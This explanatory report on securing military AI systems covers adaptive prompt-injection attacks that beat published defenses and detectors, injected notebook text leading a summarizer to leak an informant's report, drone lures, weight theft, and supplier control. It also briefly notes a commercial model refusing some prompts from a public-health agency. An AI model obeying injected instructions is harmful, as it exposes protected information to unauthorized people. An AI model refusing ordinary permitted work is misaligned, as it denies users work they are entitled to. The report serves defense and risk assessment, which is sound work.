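*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defenses had reported that almost no attacks got through, usually after trying a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated search. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defense and assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. Its attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time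 against most of the defenses.

Two defenses change the model's input, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the document. As few as 1 percent of attacks from a standard set succeeded against these defenses, but more than 95 percent of adaptive attacks did. Training the model on examples of attacks worked no better. Against one such defense, the success rate rose from 2 percent with standard attacks to 96 percent with adaptive ones.

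The adaptive attack also got past detectors, which are separate models that screen the text. It beat three of them more than 90 percent of the time and a fourth 71 percent. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block genuine documents. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

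People were better than software at finding hostile inputs that worked. Nasr and colleagues organized a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the contestants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes an even larger contest, which collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents. Just over 60,000 single attempts succeeded, or about 3 percent, but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts. Those agents are now old, and newer models may resist attacks better.

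An enemy attacking the summarizer also gets less feedback than the contestants did. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search the detectors' scores, so it could learn from each failure. An enemy who plants a sentence in a notebook never sees the summary on the Secret network and may not know whether anyone loaded the report. But the summarizer runs a commercial model, and the enemy can probably buy access to the public version and practice on that. The practice will be less useful if the army's version has different instructions or extra training, so the owner should keep those details secret. Secrecy shouldn't be the main defense, though. One defense in the study relied on a hidden second run of the task, and attackers who didn't know how it worked still beat it 76 percent of the time.

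### When a wrong answer becomes a wrong action

If the summarizer can only write a page of text, a successful injection produces a bad summary, and an analyst who knows the reports may notice that the bridge is missing. If the summarizer can also send messages or request drone flights, the software may carry out the injected instruction before an analyst reads the summary.

The danger depends on which permissions the owner combines. A model that can search the whole document store but can't send anything can still put the wrong report into a summary. A model that can send messages but can read only one harmless file has no secrets to pass on. If a model can both search the store and send messages, a sentence in a captured notebook could lead it to find an informant's report and send it to people who aren't allowed to read it.

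Some companies are connecting language models directly to weapons. In a test in California, a large model from the company Scout AI received a typed command and divided the mission among smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones. One drone then blew up an unarmed truck without real-time human intervention, according to Jacobs in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. Scout AI says that its systems follow US military rules. The demonstration had no reported attacker, so it provides little evidence of how one of the models would respond to a false instruction or a truck painted to deceive it.

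Image models can cause wrong actions too. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) shows that researchers could lure three consumer drones close enough to catch them with a net gun or crash them. The drones follow a person or object by camera and steer by their models' output, so errors did more harm than a mislabeled photograph would have done by itself.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a red team attacks the summarizer 300 times and never succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independent of the others, the chance of 300 misses in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest success rate that the test leaves plausible:

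p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The owner can therefore be 95 percent confident that an attack succeeds less than about 1 percent of the time. That sounds safe, but an enemy can try more than once. At a rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

| Attempts by the red team, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that an enemy succeeds at least once in 100 attempts at that rate |
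|---|---|---|
| 21 | 13.3% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The last column shows the worst case consistent with each test's results. The real rate could be far lower, but a small test can't show that. To bring the figure below 5 percent, the red team would need about 5,800 unsuccessful attempts. Software can make that many attempts on the summarizer in about a day. For the drone, each attempt may require a printed patch, a vehicle and a flight.

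The first row matches Shrestha and colleagues' 21 physical attempts, all of which failed. Their simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1 percent, which is below the 13.3 percent limit, so the failures neither confirm nor rule out that prediction. The photographs also came from only seven camera positions, and pictures from the same position tend to give the same result. If they are counted as seven independent attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 35 percent. An owner who pays for 300 attempts should likewise make sure that they differ in more than wording.

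Assuming that repeated attacks succeed or fail independently can be very misleading, as a US government test shows. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) reported on injection attacks against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. If every attempt had had an independent 57 percent chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have resisted nearly all the repeats. Changing the attack was more effective than repeating it. New attacks that a red team wrote for that model succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the strongest existing attack.

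An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption by studying each failure before trying again, so the hundredth attempt has a better chance than the first. Once they find an attack that works, they can use it in every document until someone notices. The 300 clean trials show that the system resisted the attacks the testers thought of, but they give no upper bound on the success rate of an attack designed later.

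Along with the test score, the approval file should record how many people were on the red team, how long they had, what they knew about the defenses, what feedback they got and whether they could change their methods. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defense in the system. A month of failed attempts by a well-informed team is better evidence of security than 30,000 failed attempts from a fixed list.

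### What commercial testers miss and what AI companies do better

A vulnerability scanner may find that the summarizer's server needs a patch, but its list of known flaws doesn't include hostile inputs such as a striped truck or a sentence in a captured notebook. DoD calls scanning only one element of risk management and also requires tests of whether a model performs within accepted limits. But those tests may measure average accuracy on ordinary data, which can miss inputs an enemy has prepared, just as it misses a backdoor.

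In a penetration test, a customer hires people to try to break into its computers, typically for a week or two, and agrees with them on which machines they may attack. The testers look for weak passwords, badly configured servers and ways to move from one account to another. Many testing firms now also test chatbots for prompt injection. If they use only a fixed list of attacks, they may report that 1 percent of attacks succeed against a system that an attacker who adapts to its defenses would beat almost every time. Very few firms test physical attacks on image recognition, for example by putting a printed pattern on a truck and photographing it from the air to see whether the system still recognizes the truck.

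The drone still needs an ordinary penetration test, because an attacker who gets into the ground station can change the digital photographs directly, without worrying about printers, weather or distance. Good network security limits the enemy to physical changes such as paint, which work less reliably.

For language models, AI companies' own red teams may well be better than anything an army has. They know how the model was trained and can test it every day, and the companies' researchers helped to break the 12 defenses. According to DARPA, Bastian says that nobody has a well-developed way to assess AI systems already on the battlefield. A headquarters that hires a small team to repeat general jailbreak tests would probably learn less than it could from the developer's full results.

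Those results cover the model as the developer tests it. The developer's staff may never have seen the headquarters' document store, its permissions or the kind of report its analysts load. They also choose which results to publish. The summarizer's owner should ask for the complete results, including the failures and the number of attempts, and have the army's testers test the finished system. The testers can plant harmless instructions in invented reports and see whether the summaries change.

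The drone's owner can borrow less from industry. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that commercial red teams concentrate on generative AI, such as language models, rather than the older kinds of machine learning that armies build into vehicles and drones. The small company that supplies the drone's model may have no red team. Military testers have ranges, aircraft and real launchers, so they are probably the better choice for this system.

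### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

Testing can't rule out a successful attack, so the owner should limit what an attack can achieve. The limits belong in ordinary software or hardware outside the model, where a hostile input can't change them. The simplest limit for the summarizer is to give it no tools, or, if it needs one, only a document search that checks the analyst's permissions.

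Some tools can be made safer by deciding on the actions before the model reads any untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested such a design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of ten reports and wants it sent to the brigade commander:

1. One model sees only the analyst's request and writes a short plan: open the ten reports, summarize them, send the result to the commander.
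2. A second model reads the reports and writes the summary, but has no access to any tools.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks each step against fixed rules about who may receive which information.

In this two-model design, a sentence in a captured notebook can't add a recipient, because the second model can't send anything and the first never receives the notebook's text. Agents completed 77 percent of a standard set of tasks with this design, compared with 84 percent without it. The design doesn't protect the content of the summary, so the notebook could still cause the summary to leave out the bridge. The summary should therefore link each statement to its source and list any reports it did not use, so that the analyst can check them.

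The usual limit on the drone is a person who must approve its attacks. In a DARPA test at Fort Knox, four robotic vehicles moved and detected targets on their own, but a human operator had to approve every engagement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. Such approval is only as reliable as the evidence the operator sees. An operator who sees only the word "launcher" on a map will tend to repeat the model's mistake, but one who sees the photograph may recognize that the target is a bus.

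Operators also need time to examine the images. During a US exercise in Morocco in 2026, staff using an AI platform took three minutes to make a targeting decision that an officer said might have taken two or three hours five years earlier, according to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). A human approved that target too. Three minutes may be enough to study one photograph, but not 40. The system's owner can test whether operators have enough time by inserting labels known to be false into a full-speed exercise and counting how many the operators approve.

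Approval doesn't help with a launcher that the model has missed. A second look from another direction might help, since the patch that Shrestha and colleagues simulated had no effect at low angles. But they designed it for an overhead camera, and an enemy could also paint the sides of the truck. A second pass also uses fuel and gives the enemy another chance to shoot the drone down.

If the model helps to steer the aircraft, separate software can enforce a minimum height and a boundary on the map. If the consumer drones had used a range sensor instead of the camera to keep a minimum distance, luring them within reach of a net gun would probably have been much harder. Engineers can test a fixed rule like this far more thoroughly than a model, because they can check every altitude at which it should take effect. A commercial penetration tester is also useful, since the rule protects the drone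 only if nobody can log in and switch it off.

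## Preventing theft of the model, including from captured equipment

An enemy with a copy of the model's weights can prepare much better attacks. They can test painted trucks or hostile sentences on the model in private, as often as they like, and use only the ones that work. Woo and Lee had this kind of access to a detector when they designed their car patches. The owner therefore has to protect every copy of the weights, including those in the supplier's offices, in the data center and on each aircraft.

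### What stolen weights are worth

Theft is also a very cheap way to get a capable model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A thief also needs the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), but may be able to infer it from the weights. The developer can't monitor, correct or withdraw a stolen copy, and may not notice the theft, because the original is still in place. The weights may also reveal traces of the training data, such as the informant's report.

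An enemy who stole the weights of the summarizer's model could run it without the supplier's safety rules and monitoring, and would also get whatever the army added in fine-tuning. If the supplier started from an open-weight model, only the army's additions are secret.

A foreign army would want a copy of the drone's model to learn what mistakes it makes. The model cost far less to train, and an army hardly needs to steal it to recognize trucks. With a copy, the army could find out which vehicles the model misses and from which angles, then position its own vehicles to avoid detection without printing any adversarial patches.

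### RAND's five security levels

RAND, a US research institute, interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the kind of attacker it should stop. People who discuss AI model security now commonly use this scale.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the measures it adds |
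|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, two people to approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Separate machines for the weights, hardware limits on outgoing data |
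| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND asks for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 also allows no more than 20 people to copy the weights.

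Commercial and government certificates cover only part of the security needed to prevent model theft. RAND lists the NIST requirements behind CMMC Level 2 as one of many measures at SL3, and the FedRAMP High standards as one of many at SL4. A company could hold a FedRAMP High authorization and still lack a hardware limit on outgoing data or the security team of about 100 people that SL4 calls for.

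RAND also warns that its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. If a supplier claims to be at SL3, the owner should ask who checked this, how they tried to steal the weights, and whether the testers were given the same access as an employee.

The experts largely agreed on the measures for the two lowest levels and disagreed most about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. A military owner worries mainly about states, so it depends on the levels with the weakest evidence. Congress's top tier of protection for suppliers also doesn't settle which level suppliers need.

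### The top level and where developers stand

In 2024 RAND concluded that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Work since then has concentrated on making SL5 achievable.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The preliminary draft covers measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as shielded buildings and more secure AI chips. It aims to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and switch it on within six months of deciding to. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national effort toward the same goal.

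RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that proven technologies are enough to build an SL5 data center today if it only runs finished models. The design uses data diodes, which let data through in one direction only, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. Users have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. This fits the summarizer quite well, since it already runs on a closed network, though fixed software could make it harder to supply new models within 30 days. The data center is still only a design, and the report recommends detailed engineering and a prototype as the next steps.

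In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker notes that AI developers' security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and that researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report concluding that neither existing data centers nor the AI companies could keep state attackers from stealing weights.

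Anthropic has been more open than most. The stronger protection it announced for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programs that specifically target the company. That is roughly SL3 without its full protection against insiders. The statement is old, and Anthropic may have done more since, but the 2028 target suggests that the industry as a whole still can't reliably stop the attackers who matter most to an army.

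Government guidance is at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft, examines threats and security gaps in AI data centers and makes basic recommendations. It is relevant to suppliers because Congress told the department to draw on NIST's publications for its supplier framework.

### How long a theft takes over a network

A large model's size helps protect it from theft because the file takes a long time to send. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 10 megabits a second takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days.

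An owner can make copying the weights out much slower by limiting outgoing traffic. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting total traffic out of the protected machines each year to about 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of 12.7 kilobits a second.

| What the thief copies | At 10 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 12.7 kilobits a second |
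|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 1 terabyte | 9 days | 93 days | 20 years |
| The same model stored at a quarter of the precision, 250 gigabytes | 2.3 days | 23 days | 5 years |
| Small image model, 50 megabytes | 40 seconds | 7 minutes | 9 hours |

A limit on how fast data can leave the server slows a theft even if nobody notices the thief. The limit has to be in hardware, for example a cable that can't carry data any faster, because an attacker who controls the server can change a software setting. The theft would then take years, during which the supplier has many chances to discover it and the model goes out of date.

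RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are practical. Some called them incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. If a model writes 100 tokens a second at about four bytes each, a single answer uses 3.2 kilobits a second, so the SL4 limit would allow only about four answers at a time, too few for any public chatbot.

The summarizer could stay well within the 50 gigabytes allowed. If 200 analysts each request 50 one-page summaries a day, at 3,000 bytes a page, the model sends out 30 megabytes a day, or about 11 gigabytes a year. An army can accept this limit because it runs its own copy for only a few hundred people, whereas the same limit would ruin its supplier's business.

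The defense fails if the useful part of the model is small. A thief can often reduce the precision of the weights and still have a good model, and a quarter of the weights might be enough in designs that use only some of them for each answer. RAND therefore advises owners to assume the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual one. That would limit the summarizer to 5 gigabytes a year, less than half of what its analysts need. The owner would have to shorten the summaries, keep more of the analysts' computers inside the protected network, or accept a higher limit. For the drone's model, a traffic limit is practically useless.

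A limit on the network also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk or stealing a less protected copy. Thiergart and colleagues propose sending large transfers between sites on encrypted physical media, which would then need their own guards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists both sophisticated insiders and states as threats to these centers. Coworkers can help identify insiders. According to RAND, a Defense Department report found that people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of the employee theft convictions it examined.

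Design ideas are even harder to keep secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that an employee can pass on some of them in a brief conversation.

### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights, by sending it a large number of questions and training another model to give similar answers. This is called distillation, and developers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The copy is usually weaker than the original but costs far less than a model developed from scratch.

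In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. By its account, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and collected more than 16 million exchanges. Outsiders can't check these figures, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. At 2,000 characters each, 16 million answers would come to 32 gigabytes, about 3 percent of the size of a one-terabyte model. The SL4 traffic limit would have allowed that much output within a year.

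Suppliers have to look for patterns in the questions instead. RAND recommends limits on each account and software that adds up unusual activity over many small sessions and across users, since an attacker can divide the work among thousands of accounts. A strict filter will also block some honest customers who ask many questions.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum treats distillation as a national security problem. The White House gave the Defense and Energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until about October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The NSA's AI Security Center is to carry out the agency's part. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to protect AI systems from foreign theft and manipulation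 while speeding up their use.

The partnerships may include sharing intelligence on attackers, joint red-team exercises, and help with securing data centers and vetting staff. Help with vetting could be the most valuable, because Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough for SL5 without the government. Companies don't have to take part, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the partnerships as an incentive that goes with lucrative contracts. An owner can ask the supplier whether it has joined and what it receives.

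Distillation threatens the supplier more than the headquarters, since outsiders can't send questions to a model on the Secret network. The drone's model becomes vulnerable when an enemy captures a working drone, because they can show it thousands of photographs and record the labels without reading the weights.

### What an enemy can get from a captured drone

In December 2011 Iran captured a US RQ-170 surveillance drone almost intact. It later displayed what it called a copy, and in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials said was modeled on the American one. Nobody outside Iran knows how much data its engineers recovered from the onboard computers.

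As a basic protection, the army encrypts the drone's model file before loading it, so the file is useless without the key. But if the key is stored on the same disk, an enemy who captures the drone gets both. A separate security chip can hold the key and release it only after verified boot has confirmed that the drone is running the army's own software.

Unlike a laptop, a drone that restarts in midair has no user present to enter a password, and it may have no radio link. It must therefore carry everything needed to decrypt the model, which an enemy with a good laboratory and enough time may be able to extract. The hardware makes extraction slow and expensive, but probably not impossible.

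The drone can also destroy the key before anyone gets to it. In 2001 a US Navy surveillance aircraft had to land in China after a collision, and its crew did not destroy all the classified material in time. Erasing a 32-byte key takes a fraction of a second and leaves the stored model unreadable. The drone must also overwrite its working memory, because the model is unencrypted there during flight and memory chips can keep their contents for seconds or minutes after losing power.

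Tamper sensors can trigger this when they detect an opened case, an unusual voltage or extreme cold, and a small battery keeps them working after the main power fails. Commercial products already protect keys this way. Under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for encryption equipment, a level 3 module must erase its unprotected keys if someone opens its cover. This protects the chip that holds the key but not the processor that runs the model. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection wherever secret data exists in readable form, which includes the processor and its memory.

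The US Defense Department's anti-tamper directive, 5200.47E, aims to prevent or delay reverse engineering. It requires programs to protect "critical program information", the features that give US forces a technical advantage. That can include software algorithms, so the drone's model could qualify, but only if the program's officials identify it as critical. They might overlook it because the supplier sells a similar model to civilians. The detailed technical requirements are not public, so a company new to military work will need to get them from the program office.

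NIST's general catalog also has a tamper resistance control, SR-9, which calls for a tamper protection program but lets the owner choose its methods and strength. Auditors of commercial cloud services look mainly at locks, guards and cameras. That is reasonable for a server that stays in its building, but a drone that has crashed is unguarded.

### Trusted execution environments and the attacks of 2025

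Like prompts, the weights have to be readable while the model is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so other software can read only scrambled data. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing.

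For the summarizer, it could work like this:

1. The army encrypts the weights and keeps the key.
2. The cloud company starts the model's software inside the protected area.
3. The processor computes a hash of that software and signs it with a secret key that belongs to the chip. The signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The army checks the attestation and sends the key for the weights only if the hash is the one it expects.
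5. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and lets out nothing but summaries.

Confidential computing keeps the model's weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), so a cloud administrator who copied the server's memory would get nothing readable. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights. RAND also said that the TEE must resist physical attacks, which the versions for AI chips did not do in 2024. According to Thiergart and colleagues, gaps remained in 2026, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied partly on a TEE in the server's main processor and commercial threat models excluded physical attacks.

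In autumn 2025, researchers demonstrated three attacks that show how much that exclusion matters. Battering RAM, by a team from KU Leuven and two British universities, defeated the protection on Intel and AMD servers with a device that cost about $50. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the secret key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestations. TEE.fail, by a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue, used similar attacks on newer Intel and AMD servers. The team could also use the stolen keys to make Nvidia's protection for AI chips appear to be working when it wasn't.

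All three attacks require physical access to the server. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist such attacks. That position is defensible for a cloud company, because an attacker would have to get past the guards and tamper with a particular machine. The summarizer's owner can still use confidential computing to limit what the cloud company's administrators see. A stolen signing key could make an unprotected machine look safe, so the army should send its own key only to machines on a list it has checked.

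On a battlefield, the enemy should be expected to capture the machine. If the headquarters moves the summarizer to a server in a truck and then has to abandon the truck, the enemy will have the same access these researchers had, and plenty of time to use it. The staff need a way to destroy the keys quickly and a person assigned to do it.

The 2025 tests don't show how well the drone's computer would resist an attack, because it uses a different type of chip from those tested. Some small computers have their memory mounted directly on the processor, which makes the memory harder to reach. The owner can find out by having a laboratory try to extract the model from several of the drone's computers, and recording how long it takes and how much it costs.

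### When erasing the model costs more than losing it

Suppose the enemy recovers 20 drones over a campaign and the key erasure works 95 percent of the time. If failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one drone still has a usable key is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If the enemy captures 20 drones and the tamper protection on each works 99 percent of the time, the chance that it fails on at least one is 18 percent. At 99.9 percent, the chance is 2 percent. All the drones carry the same model, so the enemy needs only one success. The real chance could be higher, since a laboratory that gets around the sensors on one aircraft can use the same method on the others.

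Making the sensors more sensitive improves these odds, but then the drone will also erase its key after a hard landing, on a very cold morning or when battery power dips. If that happens on 2 percent of flights, the army loses 20 missions in every 1,000. Engineers also can't set the drone to erase its key when it loses radio contact, because jamming would trigger the erasure.

The owner can make false alarms less disruptive by having the drone erase only the key, which technicians can reload in minutes after landing. Ordinary flight software should be able to bring the aircraft home without the model. The drone can also wait for two signs, such as an impact followed by an opened case, before erasing the key, though a careful enemy may then avoid triggering the second.

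Another option is to put a time limit on the key. Technicians load the key before takeoff, and the security chip discards it after the planned flight time plus a margin. This works without a radio link, and it stops an enemy from switching on a recovered drone a week later and showing it photographs. It doesn't protect a drone that crashes early, and it can end a useful mission that runs long.

The army should plan for leaks, since some copies of the model will probably get out. Regular retraining makes a stolen model less useful, although a new version trained from the old one may share many of its weaknesses. If the model is similar to one that anybody can download, tamper protection may not be worth the expense and added weight on a small aircraft. The money might be better spent on securing the supplier's office, where a thief could copy the same file onto a memory stick.

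Where the model does deserve protection, the owner should measure two kinds of failure in the same tests: how often the key survives a simulated capture, and how often the drone erases it during ordinary flying. The owner can then include both figures in the approval file for the authorizing official.

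## Preventing the supplier from disabling or changing the system

An army can also lose a working model if its own supplier closes the account, replaces the model or ends the service. NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to block, disable or degrade an AI system that people depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no one can "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

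The wording is ambiguous. It may allow a company to shut a system down for maintenance if the government agrees, or the government's approval may matter only for changes. The White House also didn't define "materially" or "depend on". The summarizer's owner could settle this in the contract by treating any change to the model's weights, standing instructions, filters or settings as material. Routine server patches could then go ahead under a general approval.

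### Why civilian suppliers keep these powers

A company that buys an AI service usually rents access to a model on the supplier's computers. The supplier can improve the model, add a filter after discovering a new kind of misuse, suspend a customer who breaks the usage rules, and retire old models to free computers for new ones. Most customers benefit, because the supplier fixes a fault once for everyone and would have to charge more if it kept every old version running.

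Civilian customers get some protection. Several AI companies sell access to dated versions that they promise not to change, and Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. A SOC 2 auditor checks whether the supplier tests and approves its own changes before releasing them. A customer who dislikes a change can complain or leave. Under the memorandum, by contrast, the government has to approve a change before the supplier makes it.

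### What the supplier can do under each form of delivery

The supplier's power over a model depends mostly on where the model runs and who administers it. The table shows the usual arrangement, which a contract can change.

| Form of delivery | Can the supplier switch it off? | Can it change the model? | Can it see how the army uses it? | Can it enforce its own usage limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
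| Service run by the supplier | Yes, at once | Yes, at any time | Yes, within the limits of the contract | Yes, with filters, refusals and closed accounts |
| Copy in a government cloud, managed by the supplier | Yes | Yes, unless the army controls the installation of updates | Usage logs, and sometimes content | Yes, with filters and refusals |
| Isolated copy, hosted by another company | No, unless the software needs a license check | Only by supplying a new version that the army accepts | No, unless its own staff work inside | Only through refusals trained into the model, and the contract |
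| Weights held by the government on its own hardware | No, with the same exception | Only by supplying a new version that the army accepts | Only what the army sends back | As for an isolated copy, but the army may be able to train the refusals away |

The White House referred to any "commercial entity", which includes cloud companies. An isolated copy prevents the model's developer from disabling the system, but the company that owns the data center can still turn off the machines. Under a strict reading of the requirement, only the last row of the table meets it. The government would have to run its own data centers, although large cloud companies are often better than the government at patching and monitoring them.

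Refusals trained into a model are part of its weights, so they remain even on a closed network with no link to the supplier. If the developer trained the model not to discuss nerve agents, a model used to summarize reports may refuse to summarize one about a chemical attack.

The lawsuits between Anthropic and the Defense Department led to an unusually detailed public description of an isolated copy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the department or its main contractor a special model, Claude Gov, and afterward could not view prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The usage limits existed "purely" in the contract. A monitoring tool recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

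The commercial version of Claude had safeguards that could intervene in real time. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, used that version and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its contractors to fix this. The technical description of Claude Gov comes from an Anthropic executive's declaration, not an independent inspection, but the government didn't rebut it and relied on part of it in its own argument.

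### How a silent update undoes earlier tests

A test result applies to one set of weights with particular instructions, filters and settings. If the supplier changes any of these without telling the owner, the approval file describes a system that the analysts no longer use. The red team's thousands of failed attacks on the old version, for instance, are little evidence that the new one is secure.

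A model can change a lot under the same name. In a 2023 study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. The older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task over those months. Both models are long out of date and the task is narrow, but a customer who had tested GPT-4 in March would have had the wrong accuracy figure by June.

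A model's errors can also change while its average accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions of the drone's model each mislabel 50 of 1,000 test photographs. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will mislabel only two or three of the same photographs, and the new version will mislabel about 47 that the old one got right. Related versions normally share more mistakes than that, but the army should still compare the labels photograph by photograph, because the new mistakes might all involve one type of launcher.

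The simplest remedy is to use a fixed version of the system. If the army runs a copy on its own hardware, it can check the file's hash to confirm that the file has not changed. If the supplier runs the system as a service, the army can only send the same set of questions each day and compare the answers. If an update changes 2 percent of answers, a set of 150 questions has a 95 percent chance of including at least one whose answer changed. Language models often vary their wording even without an update, so the army first has to measure how much the answers differ when the system stays the same.

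A fixed version eventually goes out of date, so the owner also needs enough notice to test its replacement. If testing takes four weeks, repairs take two and approval takes another four, 60 days' notice isn't enough. The contract should require that the old version keep running until the army accepts the new one, however long that takes.

According to Anthropic, the department and outside cloud companies already tested each replacement for Claude Gov before approving it for operations. They used prompts that resembled real work and compared the answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic didn't supervise these tests. The tests should catch a general loss of quality, but a supplier could probably hide a harmful behavior from them.

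If the new version fails in service, staff can return to the earlier one, provided they kept its instructions and software as well as its weights. They should practice the switch beforehand. The old version will still have whatever fault the update was meant to fix, so it may be suitable only for a few days.

A second supplier helps if the first withdraws completely. The White House complained of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and ordered purchasing changes to bring in models from several vendors. The second model needs its own tests and approval, and it adds little protection if both models run in the same company's data center. A second model for the drone would also have to fit on the same small computer, and technicians would have to load it before takeoff.

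Switching suppliers without a prepared replacement is slow. In March 2026 the department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. DefenseScoop reported in September that the department was poised to finish moving its classified work by October, about seven months after the order. The lawsuits may have contributed to the delay.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

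US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it received an agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

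In fall 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on the unclassified GenAI.mil network. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept the ones on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't address the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

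On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. A federal judge later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to national security.

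Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department and some other agencies. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense. The government has since conceded that no statute allowed his order to contractors. The formal designation is dated March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

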